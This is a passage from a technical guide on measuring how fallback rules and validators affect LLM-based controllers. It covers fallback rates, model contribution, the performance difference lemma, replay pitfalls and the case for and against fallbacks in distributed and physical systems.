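The fallbacks described so far kept results from falling, but a badly chosen default can lower them and make the model look worse than it is. *ttda704 at SemEval-2026 Task 6* (Tran and Dinh, 2026) describes a program entered in a competition to classify politicians' answers in interviews. The nine labels include "Explicit" for a direct answer and others for vague replies, changes of subject and refusals. The program searched the model's output for a label in three ways and, if it found none, recorded "Explicit", the most common label in the training data.

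In a diagnostic run with a version of Qwen3-32B that they had trained for the task, the program used this default for 117 of 308 answers, or 38%. The run scored 0.0734 on macro F1, which ranges from 0 to 1. F1 combines *precision*, the share of a label's uses that are correct, with *recall*, the share of the true cases that receive the label:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Macro F1 is the plain average over all nine labels, so a rare label counts as much as a common one. A program that ignored the model and always answered "Explicit" would have a recall of 1 for that label and a precision of 0.295, because 91 of the 308 test answers are truly explicit. Its F1 would be 0.456 for "Explicit" and 0 for the other eight labels, for an average of 0.051. The more often the program uses its default, the closer the score gets to 0.051, even if the model might have answered correctly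 in a readable format.

Tran and Dinh attribute the poor score to the formatting failures, but those can explain only part of it. If the other 191 answers had all been correct and the failures had been spread evenly across the labels, macro F1 would have been about 0.76. So most of the readable answers must have been wrong, or the program misread them. Before using the default, the program accepted any valid label anywhere in the output, and an output that mentions several labels may include the wrong one first.

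When Tran and Dinh switched on the model's reasoning mode, the program used no defaults in 100 answers and macro F1 rose to 0.2362. This improvement doesn't measure how much the default had lowered the score, because reasoning can also improve the classification itself and the second run used a sample of 100 answers instead of the full 308.

Whether defaults raise or lower the model's score depends on the measure. If the competition had scored plain accuracy, about 35 of the 117 defaults would probably have been right by luck, and the model would have been credited with answers it never gave. Similarly, a heating controller that defaults to "off" would raise the model's score in summer and lower it in winter. The remedy is to report the number of defaults next to the score and to score the readable answers separately.

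### What the fallback rate counts

Since results can hide a failing model, engineers need to watch the fallback rate directly and know what it counts. *REASONING COMPILER* (Tang, Priebe and colleagues, 2025) uses language models to speed up the code that runs neural networks. The model can propose several changes to the code at once, such as splitting a loop into blocks, and a search program discards the invalid ones and explores the results of the rest. The program counts a fallback only if every proposal in a step is invalid, in which case an ordinary search without the model chooses the next change.

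Like retries, this definition can make an unreliable model look much better. If a step has *k* independent proposals, each invalid with probability *q*, the fallback rate is *q*^*k*. The highest rate that Tang and colleagues report is 17.2%. With three proposals per step, as in the sample answer in their prompt, that rate would mean about 56% of proposals were invalid, since 0.556³ ≈ 0.172. If the proposals in a step tend to fail together, the share is lower, with a minimum of 17.2%. The fallback rate alone is not enough to determine the exact share.

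The next table lists the fallback rates and speedups for one part of a Llama 3 model. The speedups are for the new code relative to the original, after the search had tried 36 and 600 versions.

| Source of proposals | Fallback rate | Speedup after 36 | Speedup after 600 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 0% | 7.08 | 11.33 |
| OpenAI o1-mini | 0% | 4.64 | 11.77 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.08% | 9.68 | 9.81 |
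| DeepSeek-Distill 32B | 0.17% | 8.14 | 9.98 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 10.50% | 5.87 | 10.52 |
| DeepSeek-Distill 7B | 17.20% | 4.86 | 11.58 |
| Search without a language model | – | 4.68 | 9.94 |

After 600 versions, the model with the highest fallback rate had the second-best result, and Llama 3.3 70B, which almost never fell back, did about as well as the search with no model. Given enough attempts, the search compensates for many weak proposals. Early on, when the search had made fewer attempts, the 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model was barely ahead of the search alone, but o1-mini, which had no fallbacks, was slightly behind it. As with ThermoLLM, a low fallback rate meant only that the program could use the proposals.

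### One model, two fallback rates

The fallback rate also depends on how the controller prompts the model. *CellScientist* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) used language models to guide a search for programs that predict how cells respond to drugs. At each step, the model chose the next design from a short menu. The paper compared four versions of the search that used the model, with 180 decisions each.

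Gemini 3 Pro gave a valid answer in all 720 decisions. Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small model, needed the fallback in 80 of 720 (11.1%), but the rate varied by method. It fell back in 10 of 180 decisions (5.6%) with the CellScientist controller, in 70 of 180 (38.9%) with a controller modelled on an earlier system called AIDE, and in none with the other two methods. The model and its settings were the same throughout, so the difference must come from the menus and the form of answer that each method required. A fallback rate quoted for Qwen without naming the controller could therefore be wrong by a factor of seven.

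CellScientist's fallback is also almost impossible to detect from the results. The controller ranks the possible changes by fixed rules and shows the model the top two. The prompt tells the model to prefer the first unless the feedback favours the second. If the model's answer is invalid, the program takes the first, which the model was already supposed to favour.

This may explain why the two models did about equally well. After three designs, CellScientist's average lead over random selection was 0.0361 with Gemini 3 Pro and 0.0364 with the tiny Qwen model, measured as a correlation between predicted and actual responses. Li and colleagues present this as evidence that the method works with different models, but the results would also be similar if the fixed ranking accounted for nearly all of the lead. They tested the ranking and the model's choice together, so the results don't show how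 much each contributed.

A source label would not show whether the model chooses differently from the fallback rules. If the rules pick the first option and the model always did too, every decision would count as "model accepted" and the fallback rate would be zero, although the rules alone would have made the same choices. Engineers can check for this by recording how often the model chose something other than the fallback's option.

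### Clusters, consequences and zero counts

An average rate also leaves out when the fallbacks happened. Suppose a building controller that acts every 15 minutes uses its fallback in 1% of decisions over a 30-day month, or about 29 times. If those fallbacks are scattered, each one means 15 minutes of slightly worse control, but if they come in a row, the building goes more than seven hours without the model, perhaps on the coldest night of the month, when unusual readings are most likely to make it fail. Reporting the longest run of fallbacks alongside the rate would distinguish the two cases.

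Fallbacks can also cluster in one type of task. In the marine-robot audit, about 69 of 327 planner calls resulted in a fallback. This pooled rate of 21% obscures the fact that most cleanup plans came from the fallback. Engineers can group calls in advance, for example by task, outdoor temperature or time of day, and calculate a rate for each group.

Some decisions matter far more than others. Imagine a grid controller that makes 1,000 decisions, of which 980 are routine and 20 could cut power to a hospital. It falls back ten times, in two routine decisions and eight critical ones. The overall fallback rate is 1%, but the rate in critical decisions is 40%. A single weighted figure is also possible:

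weighted rate = total weight of the fallback decisions / total weight of all decisions

If a critical decision counts 50 times as much as a routine one, the weighted rate is (2 + 8 × 50) / (980 + 20 × 50), or about 20%. The result depends heavily on the chosen weight, so the two separate rates are easier to interpret.

A count of zero needs care as well. Gemini 3 Pro's 0 fallbacks in 720 decisions do not establish a true rate of zero. For *n* independent decisions without a fallback, the calculation used earlier for a perfect compliance record gives an upper limit on the true rate, at 95% confidence, of

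*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

which is roughly 3/*n*. For 720 decisions, the limit is about 0.4%. At that rate, a controller making 96 decisions a day could still use its fallback about once every two and a half days.

The decisions were not fully independent, because they came from 80 search runs of nine decisions each, and decisions in the same run share much of their history. In the extreme case, where all nine decisions in a run succeed or fail together, there are only 80 observations, and the upper limit on the share of faulty runs is about 3.7%. The limit also applies only to similar menus and prompts, and Qwen's results suggest how much a different controller can matter. For the two models with 0% in the compiler study, calculating a limit would require the number of search steps, since zero in 50 steps is much weaker evidence than zero in 5,000.

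### Valid answers that are wrong

A low fallback rate can be misleading in the opposite way, because a bad answer that passes the validator doesn't trigger the fallback. In the marine-robot audit, Llama2-7B had the most valid plans but the fewest successful episodes. The validator accepted plans to scan the same area twice, just as it accepted good plans.

Afoud and Wu traced such an error step by step. The question was about the son of an Italian navigator who had explored the east coast of a continent for England, and the correct answer was Sebastian Cabot. The agent correctly found that the person named in the question was born in Guadalajara, Mexico. The next subtask, to find a navigator connected with that region, returned the wrong man, Giovanni Battista Caviglia. The following subtask built on that mistake and arrived at James Cook. Both names passed every check on subtask results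 because each was a person's name and appeared in a paragraph the agent had retrieved. The checks examined each result separately, so they missed the fault, which was in how the plan connected the results. The agent then searched without success until it ran out of steps.

In that case, the agent at least ended without an answer. When a controller passes a wrong action to the equipment, there is no such sign of failure. Imagine a language model that monitors industrial machines and makes 1,600 diagnoses, all in the required format. In 20 of them, it classifies a dangerous machine as safe to run. The fallback rate is 0%, but 1.25% of the diagnoses are safety-critical errors. Those 20 look the same as the other 1,580 in the validator results and the triggers. An engineer could find them only by comparing the diagnoses with later inspections or an independent measurement.

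Some systems also test the quality of valid proposals. Tang and colleagues' program estimates the speed of each valid change before adding it to the search, which tends to avoid the poor ones. This protects the result but creates another way for weak proposals to go unnoticed, because a change that the search avoids doesn't count as a fallback.

Better checks can also raise the fallback rate while making the system safer. Suppose the engineers add a rule that no machine may be declared safe while its vibration is above a fixed limit, and the rule catches all 20 errors. The fallback now handles those cases, perhaps by stopping the machine, and the fallback rate rises from 0% to 1.25%, although the model is as reliable as before. Anyone comparing the two rates needs to know which version of the validator was used in each period, or the increase will look like a decline in the model's reliability.

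## Measuring what the model adds

Source labels and the fallback rate show how many decisions the model made, but not how much it improved the results. The *model contribution* measures that improvement as the difference in results between the hybrid system and the same system run on its fallback alone. A model can make most of the decisions and still contribute very little if the fallback would have chosen the same actions.

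### A thousand decisions

Suppose a controller makes 1,000 separate decisions, and an engineer can later tell whether each one was right. The fallback rule alone would get 800 right. In the hybrid system, the rule supplies 300 of the actions and the model supplies 700. The model makes the same choice as the rule would in 560 of its decisions and a different one in 140.

| Decisions in the hybrid system | Number | Change in right decisions |
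|---|---|---|
| The fallback acts | 300 | 0 |
| The model makes the rule's choice | 560 | 0 |
| The model corrects a wrong choice | 90 | +90 |
| The model spoils a right choice | 50 | −50 |
| Total | 1,000 | +40 |

The hybrid gets 840 right, so the model adds 4 percentage points, although it made 70% of the decisions. If it had corrected 50 choices and spoiled 90, it would still have made 70% of the decisions but would have lowered the system's accuracy by 4 points. The number of decisions in which the model differs from the rule limits how much it can add. If they differ in 14% of decisions, the model can add at most 14 points.

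Comparing the two success rates in the log would also mislead the engineer. Suppose the fallback got 210 of its 300 decisions right, or 70%. The model then got 630 of its 700 right, or 90%, and seems to be 20 points better. But the fallback had the harder cases. On the model's 700 decisions, the rule would have been right in 590, or 84.3%, so the real gap is 5.7 points. If *f* is the fallback rate, *m* the model's success rate and *r*′ the rule's success rate on the decisions that the model made, then

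model contribution = (1 − *f*)(*m* − *r*′)

which is 0.7 × 5.7, or 4 points again. A log that records outcomes contains *f* and *m*. To find *r*′, the engineer has to run the rule on the inputs to the model's decisions.

Using the same decisions for both systems also makes the estimate more precise, because only the 140 differing decisions add to the uncertainty. The 95% confidence interval is about 1.7 to 6.3 points. With two separate sets of 1,000 decisions, it would be about 0.6 to 7.4.

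### From single decisions to sequences

This arithmetic works for decisions that don't affect one another. In a heated building, earlier decisions affect later ones, and an action that looks wasteful now can save energy later. In *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning*, Kakade and Langford (2002) proved a result for such sequences that researchers now call the performance difference lemma.

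A *policy* is a way of choosing an action in every state. The *value* *V*(*s*) of a state under the fallback policy is the total reward to expect if the fallback makes every decision from there on. *Q*(*s*, *a*) is the total to expect if the controller first takes action *a* and leaves all later decisions to the fallback. The *advantage* of the action is the difference:

*A*(*s*, *a*) = *Q*(*s*, *a*) − *V*(*s*)

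For a run of *n* steps, with the time remaining counted as part of the state, the lemma is

hybrid's expected total − fallback's expected total = E[*A*(*s*₁, *a*₁) + *A*(*s*₂, *a*₂) + … + *A*(*s*ₙ, *a*ₙ)]

The expectation E averages over the states and actions along the hybrid's own path. Steps on which the fallback acts contribute zero, because taking the fallback's action and then following the fallback is the same as following the fallback throughout, so the whole gain or loss comes from the steps on which the model acts.

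Suppose a building controller makes three hourly decisions, and electricity is cheap at 6:00 and expensive afterwards. With the fallback alone, heating costs nothing at 6:00, 10 cents at 7:00 and 4 cents at 8:00, or 14 cents in total. In the hybrid, the model preheats the building at 6:00, the fallback takes over at 7:00 after a timeout, and the model heats slightly more than necessary at 8:00. The rewards here are savings, so a positive advantage means a lower cost.

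| Time | Source | Cost this hour | Cost from here on fallback alone | Cost if the hybrid's action comes first | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6:00 | Model | 6 | 14 | 12 | +2 |
| 7:00 | Fallback | 2 | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| 8:00 | Model | 5 | 4 | 5 | −1 |

The hybrid costs 13 cents, one cent less than the fallback alone, and the advantages add up to +1. The hour the fallback controlled cost only 2 cents because the model had already warmed the building, so a simple average by source would make the fallback look best.

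The proof and the table's total both rely on values canceling between steps. Each advantage equals the step's reward, plus the value of the next state, minus the value of the current one. When the steps are added together, every value except the first cancels, which leaves the hybrid's total reward minus the fallback's expected total.

Kakade and Langford's version covers an endless run in a system with finitely many states and actions, where rewards are discounted by a factor *γ* at each step. Their formula averages the advantages, giving later steps less weight, and multiplies the average by 1/(1 − *γ*) to get a total. The plain sum above is the version for finite runs, which the lecture note *Performance Difference Lemma* sets as an exercise.

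The lemma holds only under certain conditions:

- The state includes everything that affects later results or choices. ThermoLLM puts up to ten past steps in its prompt, so those steps are part of the state.
- Both systems start from the same conditions, face the same surroundings and use the same measure of reward.
- The fallback in the hybrid is exactly the one in the comparison. If it acts only after waiting four seconds for the model, its action comes later than it would have alone, and the advantage may not be zero. This hardly matters for a 15-minute controller but could matter for a car.

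The result is also an average, so a single run can differ from it by luck.

Designers can also use the lemma to build a safer system. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention* (2021), a backup policy replaces any action with a higher expected safety cost than its own (the difference is the action's advantage). No step can then add to the expected cost, so the combined system is at least as safe as the backup from the same starting conditions. This requires accurate estimates of the advantages, which a timeout or format check does not provide.

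A hybrid can also outperform both of its parts. *A Universal Policy Wrapper With Guarantees* (2026) describes a program that switches between a learned policy and a fallback. In many cases, the combination earned more reward than either policy alone. Each policy can put the system into states that the other handles well.

### Repaired, held and overridden actions

A step drops out of the sum only if the executed action is the one the fallback policy would have taken in that state. Repaired and held actions often differ from the fallback policy's choice, so they need separate treatment.

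When a program clips the model's proposed heater setting from 1.4 to 1.0, the engineer has to calculate the advantage of 1.0 over the fallback's choice, because the heater ran at 1.0. The advantage is zero if the fallback would also have chosen 1.0. Otherwise it may be positive or negative, and it is due to both the model and the repair rule. The heater could never have run at 1.4, so the engineer has no result from the original proposal for comparison. It makes sense to total the repaired steps separately from the accepted ones.

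It is unclear what "fallback alone" means when the fallback holds the last action. If a call to the model fails, Wadayama's radio controller keeps the current channel weights and power budget. If the weights start out equal, one possible baseline is a rule that sets equal weights at every step. Holding weights that the model chose ten minutes ago differs from that baseline, and it can help or hurt depending on how conditions have changed.

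The other possible baseline is a rule that keeps the current weights. Held steps then contribute zero, and the step on which the model set the weights receives all the credit or blame for leaving them in place. The total contribution is the same under both baselines, because without a model either rule leaves the weights equal throughout. But the credit falls on different steps, so an engineer who breaks the total down by source has to state which baseline they used.

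The fallback-only system should keep the same overriding rules as the hybrid system. If a fire alarm shuts down the fans in both systems, that step adds zero to the model's measured contribution. An engineer who leaves the alarm out of the fallback-only system will count its effect as part of the model's contribution.

### A planner for a 5G core network

*Measuring Bounded Autonomy for an LLM Decomposition Planner* (Pandey and Küpper, 2026) compared a model with its fallback on identical inputs. The system monitors a live test version of a 5G core, the software that registers phones on a mobile network and sets up their data sessions. When one procedure, such as creating sessions, becomes busy, the system can activate a separate handler for it instead of expanding the whole program.

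A program turns counts from the core's logs into measures of load, and fixed thresholds select one of four modes. The language model, GPT-5.4 mini, then labels the situation with one of eight intents and chooses from four handlers. Three handlers create, modify and release sessions, and the fourth observes registrations. Each intent permits only certain handlers, which leaves 208 permitted plans. The model took a median of 3 seconds to answer, and observation windows were about 40 seconds apart.

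The validator repairs a readable plan by dropping any handler that the intent does not permit. The fallback acts only if the plan is unreadable or the model is unavailable, and it activates every handler allowed in the current mode.

To see what these limits prevented, Pandey and Küpper removed the format check, the validator and the fallback but left the permitted options in the prompt. Two models broke the rules in 13 of 44 ordinary calls and in none of 24 calls with deliberately extreme inputs. In all 13, the intent and the handlers were each valid, but the combination was not. For instance, a plan might pair a surge in registrations with the handler for releasing sessions. The format check could only check each field separately, so it would have caught none of them.

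A revised format gives each intent its own list of handlers, so a plan cannot pair an intent with a handler that isn't on its list. In 68 further calls, neither the original nor the revised format produced a violation when the software enforced it during generation, so the revision added a guarantee but no observed improvement.

The rate of 13 in 44 probably overstates the problem in normal use, because the violations clustered in three borderline scenarios. In 20 windows on the live network, an unrestricted model broke the rules once. In the main live test, the model supplied 33 of 34 decisions, and none of those 33 needed repair. The fallback supplied the other decision because an access key was missing.

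The comparison with the fallback used 11 invented scenarios, each run five times. The model's plan differed from the fallback's in 20 of 55 queries. All 20 came from four scenarios that differed in every repeat, so the evidence amounts to four differing cases out of 11. The fallback activated handlers broadly, while the model usually chose the handler for the busiest procedure.

Pandey and Küpper scored the plans against a reference they had written in advance. Under that reference, a plan should use a separate handler only for the procedure under load and should observe registrations when signalling rises. The model's plans matched the reference in all 11 scenarios and the fallback's in 7, so the model corrected four of the fallback's choices and made none worse. Two of the fallback's four errors were unnecessary handlers, and the other two were missing registration observers.

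The advantage did not carry over well to new cases. On ten scenarios outside the original set, four models each matched the reference in only five or six. They tended to overlook a second busy procedure. Pandey and Küpper had also condensed the model's departures from the fallback into a rule with two clauses:

1. When the thresholds allow separate handlers, activate the one for the type of session activity that has risen most.
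2. Add the registration observer when signalling passes a threshold.

This rule matched the reference in 7 of the 10 new scenarios. Its lead of one or two scenarios is too small to show that it is better than the models, but it costs nothing to run and adds no delay. It also matched 10 of the original 11 scenarios, but this is weak evidence because the rule was derived from them. The model improved on the original fallback, but it might add nothing to a better one. Pandey and Küpper suggest using the model to discover such rules and leaving it out of the running system.

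### What the authors' reference can establish

The scores measure agreement with one team's idea of a good plan. Pandey and Küpper fixed the labels before scoring, so they could not adjust them to suit the model, but they acknowledge that another rule could label the ambiguous scenarios differently. Their reference favours plans that activate few handlers. The fallback activates many to keep the service available, even though this is less efficient, so it might score higher against a reference that gave more weight to availability.

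Agreement between models gives the reference limited support. Three models from two companies matched it in all 11 original scenarios, but they received the same prompt and may behave alike because of similar training data. Pandey and Küpper wrote three programs that encoded the reference's one-sentence rule in different ways. Each matched only nine of the 11 labels, so the sentence does not fully determine the labels. Across all 21 scenarios, the programs scored 14 to 17 and the models 15 to 17.

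The fallback's settings also affect the measurement. The replay ran the fallback with its default thresholds, which suited it. With the thresholds from the live tests, the fallback would have matched the reference in only six of the 21 scenarios, and the same model would have seemed to contribute more.

Measuring the effect on the network would be a stronger test, but the handlers in these experiments were stand-ins that carried no real traffic. The model's confidence cannot replace that measurement. In 80 answers to the new scenarios, average confidence differed by only 0.017 between those that matched the reference and those that did not. *Trace2Policy* found a similar problem with its rules, which assigned "high" confidence to 70% of correct decisions and 64% of incorrect ones.

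Pandey and Küpper fed the model ten sets of corrupted data, with negative counts or physically impossible values, three times each. All 30 plans were valid in form, but six activated handlers for no good reason. A source log would label those six "model accepted", and a comparison limited to clean inputs would not count them in the model's contribution. Six simple input checks caught all ten corruptions and raised no false alarms in 21 clean scenarios and 223 live windows, although the same team designed both the checks and the corruptions.

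### Measuring the rules instead

The Policy-as-Skill experiment by Mohsenzadegan and colleagues measured the reverse, how much rules contribute when added to a model. The rule-based controller changed 401 of 600 decisions, correcting 181 wrong answers but making 137 right ones wrong. The net gain was only 44 right answers, or 7.3 percentage points, so the number of changes was a poor guide to their value.

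The reported accuracies imply the following counts.

| Type of question | Right without the controller | Right with it | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy questions | 61 | 48 | −13 |
| Compliance checks | 95 | 98 | +3 |
| Risk classification | 106 | 71 | −35 |
| Policy conflicts | 61 | 150 | +89 |
| All 600 | 323 | 367 | +44 |

Policy conflicts account for more than the whole gain, and a program that always answered "needs review" would have scored the same 100% on them. On the other 450 questions, the controller lowered accuracy from 58.2% to 48.2%. The small changes on policy questions and compliance checks could be due to chance.

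The full system scored 11.3 points higher than a conventional system in which the model looks up documents before answering. That lead includes the effect of better document retrieval, so it does not measure the controller's effect alone. With the conflict questions excluded, the full system scored 2.2 points lower than the conventional one.

The rules add 7.3 points to a system that already has a model. The model could add a quite different amount to a system that already has the rules, but the experiment did not measure this because it did not include a run of the controller without the model.

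### A model against doing nothing

*Benchmarking LLM-Guided Control-Plane Policies for Backend Fault Isolation in HAProxy* (Chauhan and Pendyala, 2026) compared 15 models with a policy that never acts. HAProxy is a load balancer, a program that spreads requests across several servers. In groups of three to nine servers, about one in three returned an error for 5% of its requests. Every ten seconds, a model received current measurements and could change a server's share of the traffic, stop sending it new requests ("drain" it), restore it or do nothing.

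Every policy ran under the same guardrails, which allowed at most three actions per step, one drain, and a 50-point change in a server's traffic weight. The comparison policy ran in the same loop but always returned an empty plan, so the starting weights stayed in force. Each run lasted ten minutes, and there were 224 runs with models and 16 without.

With no intervention, 1.4% to 2.0% of requests failed. Most models with at least about 3 billion active parameters (the parts of a model used for each piece of text) reduced failures by around 88%. Smaller models were unreliable. One never drained a server in eight runs, and another caused nearly eight times as many failures in its worst run as doing nothing.

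Whether the models helped also depended on what was measured. Draining servers left fewer to handle the same traffic, and in runs with the larger models, the slowest 5% of requests took at least 40.4 milliseconds, compared with 15.6 without intervention. An operator who cared mainly about speed could reasonably conclude that the models made the system worse.

Doing nothing is a weak baseline for this test. Healthy servers never returned errors, and Chauhan and Pendyala identified the faulty ones afterwards by checking for any errors. A short program could have used the same information to drain them. The prompt even included such a rule, which was to halve the traffic weight of any server with persistent errors. The model therefore achieved an 88% reduction compared with no control, but its improvement over a simple rule may be close to zero.

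The guardrails' effect is also unknown. They intervened in 1.63% of the models' decision steps but had nothing to correct when the policy was to do nothing. Chauhan and Pendyala argue that unrestricted models would sometimes have drained several servers at once, but they did not run the models without guardrails. They also used only one prompt and one random seed, so the results don't separate the model's ability from the effect of the prompt's wording or show how much repeated runs would vary.

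### Comparing the designs

These experiments use different comparisons, and each isolates something different.

| Design | What changes | What the difference measures | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fallback-only run | The fallback makes every decision | What the model adds to this fallback | Needs a second run under the same conditions |
| Identical-input replay | The model and the rule receive the same recorded inputs | Where their choices differ | Leaves out effects on later states |
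| Ablation | One component is absent and the rest stay | What that component adds to the others | Gives no credit for work that another component can take over |
| Random or stub model | A simple program gives valid answers in the model's place | What the model's choices add to the surrounding rules | Random choice can be very easy to beat |

A fallback-only run directly measures what the model adds, provided everything else stays the same. *From Hand-Crafted to LLM-Based Variation Operators in Metaheuristics* (2026), a tutorial on using models in search programs, recommends giving the versions with and without the model the same evaluator, surrounding software and budget. Otherwise, the version with the model may do better only because it tried more options. The *Trace2Policy* ablation, in which the rules did better without the model, was close to a fallback-only run.

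An ablation can remove any component, including a validator or a repair rule, or exchange it for another. *Towards Hierarchical Cyber Defense with Large Language Models* (2026) describes a network defence system with a planner that chooses targets and an executor that chooses actions. The experiment first replaces a trained planner with a language model and then replaces the executor too, keeping the environment and rewards the same. This separates the effects of the two replacements, but it compares the language model with a trained program, not with having no planner.

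Removing a component can make it look useless if another one does the same job. In *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), every agent had an identical copy, so removing any one agent changed nothing and each received zero credit. A competent fallback can make a language model look useless in the same way, as may have happened in the marine-robot audit by Liu and colleagues.

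The Shapley value, a method from game theory, avoids the zero by averaging a component's contribution over every order in which the components could be added. In the example of 1,000 decisions, suppose a missing action counts as wrong, so that the model alone gets 630 right, the fallback alone 800 and the hybrid 840. The model adds 630 if it is added first and 40 if it is added second, so its Shapley value is the average, 335. The fallback adds 800 or 210, which gives it 505, and the two values sum to the hybrid's 840. The Shapley value divides credit between the components, but an engineer deciding whether to keep paying for the model needs the figure of 40, because the fallback would stay in place either way.

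Lu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Agents that Matter*, found that the method used to measure agents' contributions changes which agents seem important. In teams with a central coordinator, removing agents gave most of the credit to a few of them, while swapping their models for a different one spread it more evenly. They also tested a shortcut in which a language model estimates how the team would have done without an agent. On a set of planning tasks in Minecraft, these estimates differed from the actual results in 30% to 52% of cases, mostly by predicting success where the team failed. A model's estimate of how a control system would perform on fallback rules alone therefore can't replace an actual run.

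A random or stub model is a useful comparison when the rules restrict the options so tightly that almost any choice would work. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) compared a guided search for programs with random choices under the same constraints. About 45% of the programs from the guided search exceeded 70% accuracy, compared with 2% of the random ones, so the constraints alone could not explain the result. In *Evaluator-in-the-Loop Monte Carlo Tree Search via LLM Agents for Motif Scaffolding* (2026), a study of protein design, random choice from a library of permitted actions never succeeded, while a guided version scored 48.0 and 53.7 on the two measures of success. Both versions used the same language model, so the difference comes from the guidance, not the model.

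The best stub depends on the system. In CellScientist, fixed rules ranked two options and the model was instructed to prefer the first, so a stub that always took the first would have been a better test than one that chose at random. Any lead over that stub would have come from the model's decisions to take the second option.

### Where a one-step replay misleads

Replaying recorded inputs takes few resources, and it worked well for the 5G planner because that system observed the network without reconfiguring it, so its plans could not change the next set of measurements. In a closed loop such as a thermostat, each action affects the inputs to later decisions, and a replay can produce wrong results in several ways.

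Judging a decision by its first hour alone can miss delayed benefits. In the heating example, the model's choice to preheat at 6:00 cost 6 cents in that hour, while following the rule would have cost nothing. Preheating saved 2 cents by the end of the morning, but the first hour's figures would make it look like a mistake.

A log from a building that ran on its fallback also contains few of the situations that the model would create. Replaying that log averages advantages over the states the fallback visited, whereas the lemma averages them over the states the hybrid would visit. Kakade and Langford use the term "measure mismatch" for a related problem, in which a policy can look nearly optimal in the states it usually visits but miss large gains in states that a better policy would reach.

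Errors can also make later errors more likely. *Robots That Take Initiative* (2026) models a robot whose mistakes push it into less familiar states, where it makes more mistakes. Suppose it starts with a 5% chance of error per step and each error adds 5 percentage points to that chance. A replay that resets the state before every step would show a 5% error rate. Without resets, the expected rate after 20 steps would be about 13%, and after 19 errors the robot would fail at every step.

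Research on self-driving cars gives some evidence of how much this matters. In *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) compared scores from recorded traffic with scores from simulations in which the car's actions affected what happened next. For seven driving programs, the distance between the planned and recorded routes poorly predicted how well the programs drove in simulation. UniAD had the smallest error and the second-worst driving score. Wang and colleagues report a rank correlation of −0.36, but the figures in their table give about −0.14. With only seven programs, neither differs reliably from zero.

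A better replay score, which included collisions, staying on the road and progress, had a rank correlation of 0.90 with simulated driving across eight programs. Some programs still ranked differently in the two tests. SafeDrive, for example, ranked third in the replay and fifth in simulation, where its caution led to penalties for driving too slowly. The survey *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) therefore recommends testing with both recorded data and a simulation that reacts to the car.

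A replay can also fail to account for the time the model takes to answer. In the HAProxy benchmark, the GPT-OSS 20B model reduced failures by 88.5% at its lowest reasoning setting and by 74.0% at its highest. At the highest setting, it was so slow that it completed a median of 27.5 of its 60 scheduled decisions. A replay that waited for every answer would not have shown that the model missed decisions.

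With a good simulator, an engineer can combine the detail of a replay with the realism of a closed loop. The engineer runs the hybrid and copies the simulation twice whenever the hybrid's action differs from the fallback rule's. One copy takes the hybrid's action and then follows the fallback rule, while the other follows the rule from the start, with the same weather and occupancy in both. The difference in their outcomes estimates the advantage of that action, and the sum of these differences over the run estimates the model's contribution. A building controller that makes 672 decisions a week and departs from its rule in 14% of them would need about 94 pairs of simulations for each week.

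A real building cannot be copied to run the hybrid and the fallback side by side, so the engineer can instead randomly assign days to each. Heat stored in the walls on one day affects the next. Using blocks of several days and leaving the first hours of each block out of the comparison would reduce this carryover.

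## When the fallback itself fails

Comparing a hybrid system with its fallback assumes that the fallback works, but the fallback can be faulty. The rule may contain a programming error, read a broken sensor, or take over in a way that disrupts the equipment. Engineers may also examine the rule less closely than the model because it is short, fixed and rarely used.

### Amazon's case against fallback

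Jacob Gabrielson, an engineer at Amazon Web Services (AWS), argues against fallbacks in *Avoiding fallback in distributed systems*, an AWS article about services that run on many connected computers. In a 2019 blog post about the article, he traces the argument to "Modes Considered Harmful", an internal document he wrote in 2006.

A fallback may go months or years without running, so an error in it can stay hidden for just as long. When the error appears, the people who wrote the code may have forgotten how it works. Testing has limited value because engineers can rarely recreate the conditions of a real outage. The fallback is also usually worse than the main system in some way, since otherwise engineers would use it all the time. It takes over when something else is already going wrong.

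Gabrielson's main example dates from around 2001, when Amazon's website began showing up-to-date shipping speeds for every product. The supply-chain database that held this information could not handle the website's traffic, so each web server cached recent answers locally. If its cache failed, the server queried the database directly.

This fallback worked for months. Then all the caches failed at about the same time, every server queried the database, and the database locked up, which took down the whole website. Amazon's fulfilment centres relied on the same database, so they stopped worldwide too. Without the fallback, the website would only have stopped showing customers the shipping speeds.

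Gabrielson prefers to make the main program more reliable, or to send data out before anyone needs it. For instance, Amazon's cloud servers receive security credentials that stay valid for many hours, so the servers keep working if new credentials stop arriving.

A building controller could use a language model's plans in the same way. For example, if a call to ThermoLLM's model failed, the controller could, instead of switching to a rule, execute the second step of the previous five-step plan, which the validator has already checked. The plan would be 15 minutes old, but the model would have chosen that step for the current interval.

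### Why physical systems need a fallback

A web page can leave out a shipping speed, but a heater that receives no command is still either on or off, and the room warms or cools accordingly. *Right-to-Override for Critical Urban Control Systems* (Mushkani, 2025) proposes rules for pausing automated city systems that treat people unfairly or unsafely. Because these systems cannot simply stop, each needs a fallback that keeps a reduced service running.

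During a power shortage, Mushkani's fallback rotates outages among customers and exempts clinics and lifts. In buildings, it keeps temperature and ventilation within comfort limits. At road junctions, it runs a fixed timetable with a pedestrian phase in every cycle. In a simulation of 16 junctions, this cut the median pedestrian wait from 90.4 to 55.9 seconds and added 6.0 seconds to the average vehicle delay.

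The proposal answers some of Gabrielson's objections. Engineers validate each fallback in drills and simulations before deployment and repeat the drills periodically. Pauses have time limits, from four hours for an operator to 30 days for a civic board, which makes it harder to leave a system on its fallback unnoticed. Gabrielson makes an exception for essential fallbacks and advises running them as often as possible in normal operation.

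### Common causes

A model and its fallback may fail together, as Amazon's caches did. If a temperature sensor gets stuck at 21 °C on a cold night, the room appears warm and the model proposes no heat. A fallback rule that reads the same sensor would do the same. Engineers call this a *common cause*, a single event that makes several components fail at once. A power cut, a full disk or an overloaded computer can also be a common cause.

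The chance that both components fail on the same decision is

P(both fail) = P(model fails) × P(rule fails, given that the model has failed)

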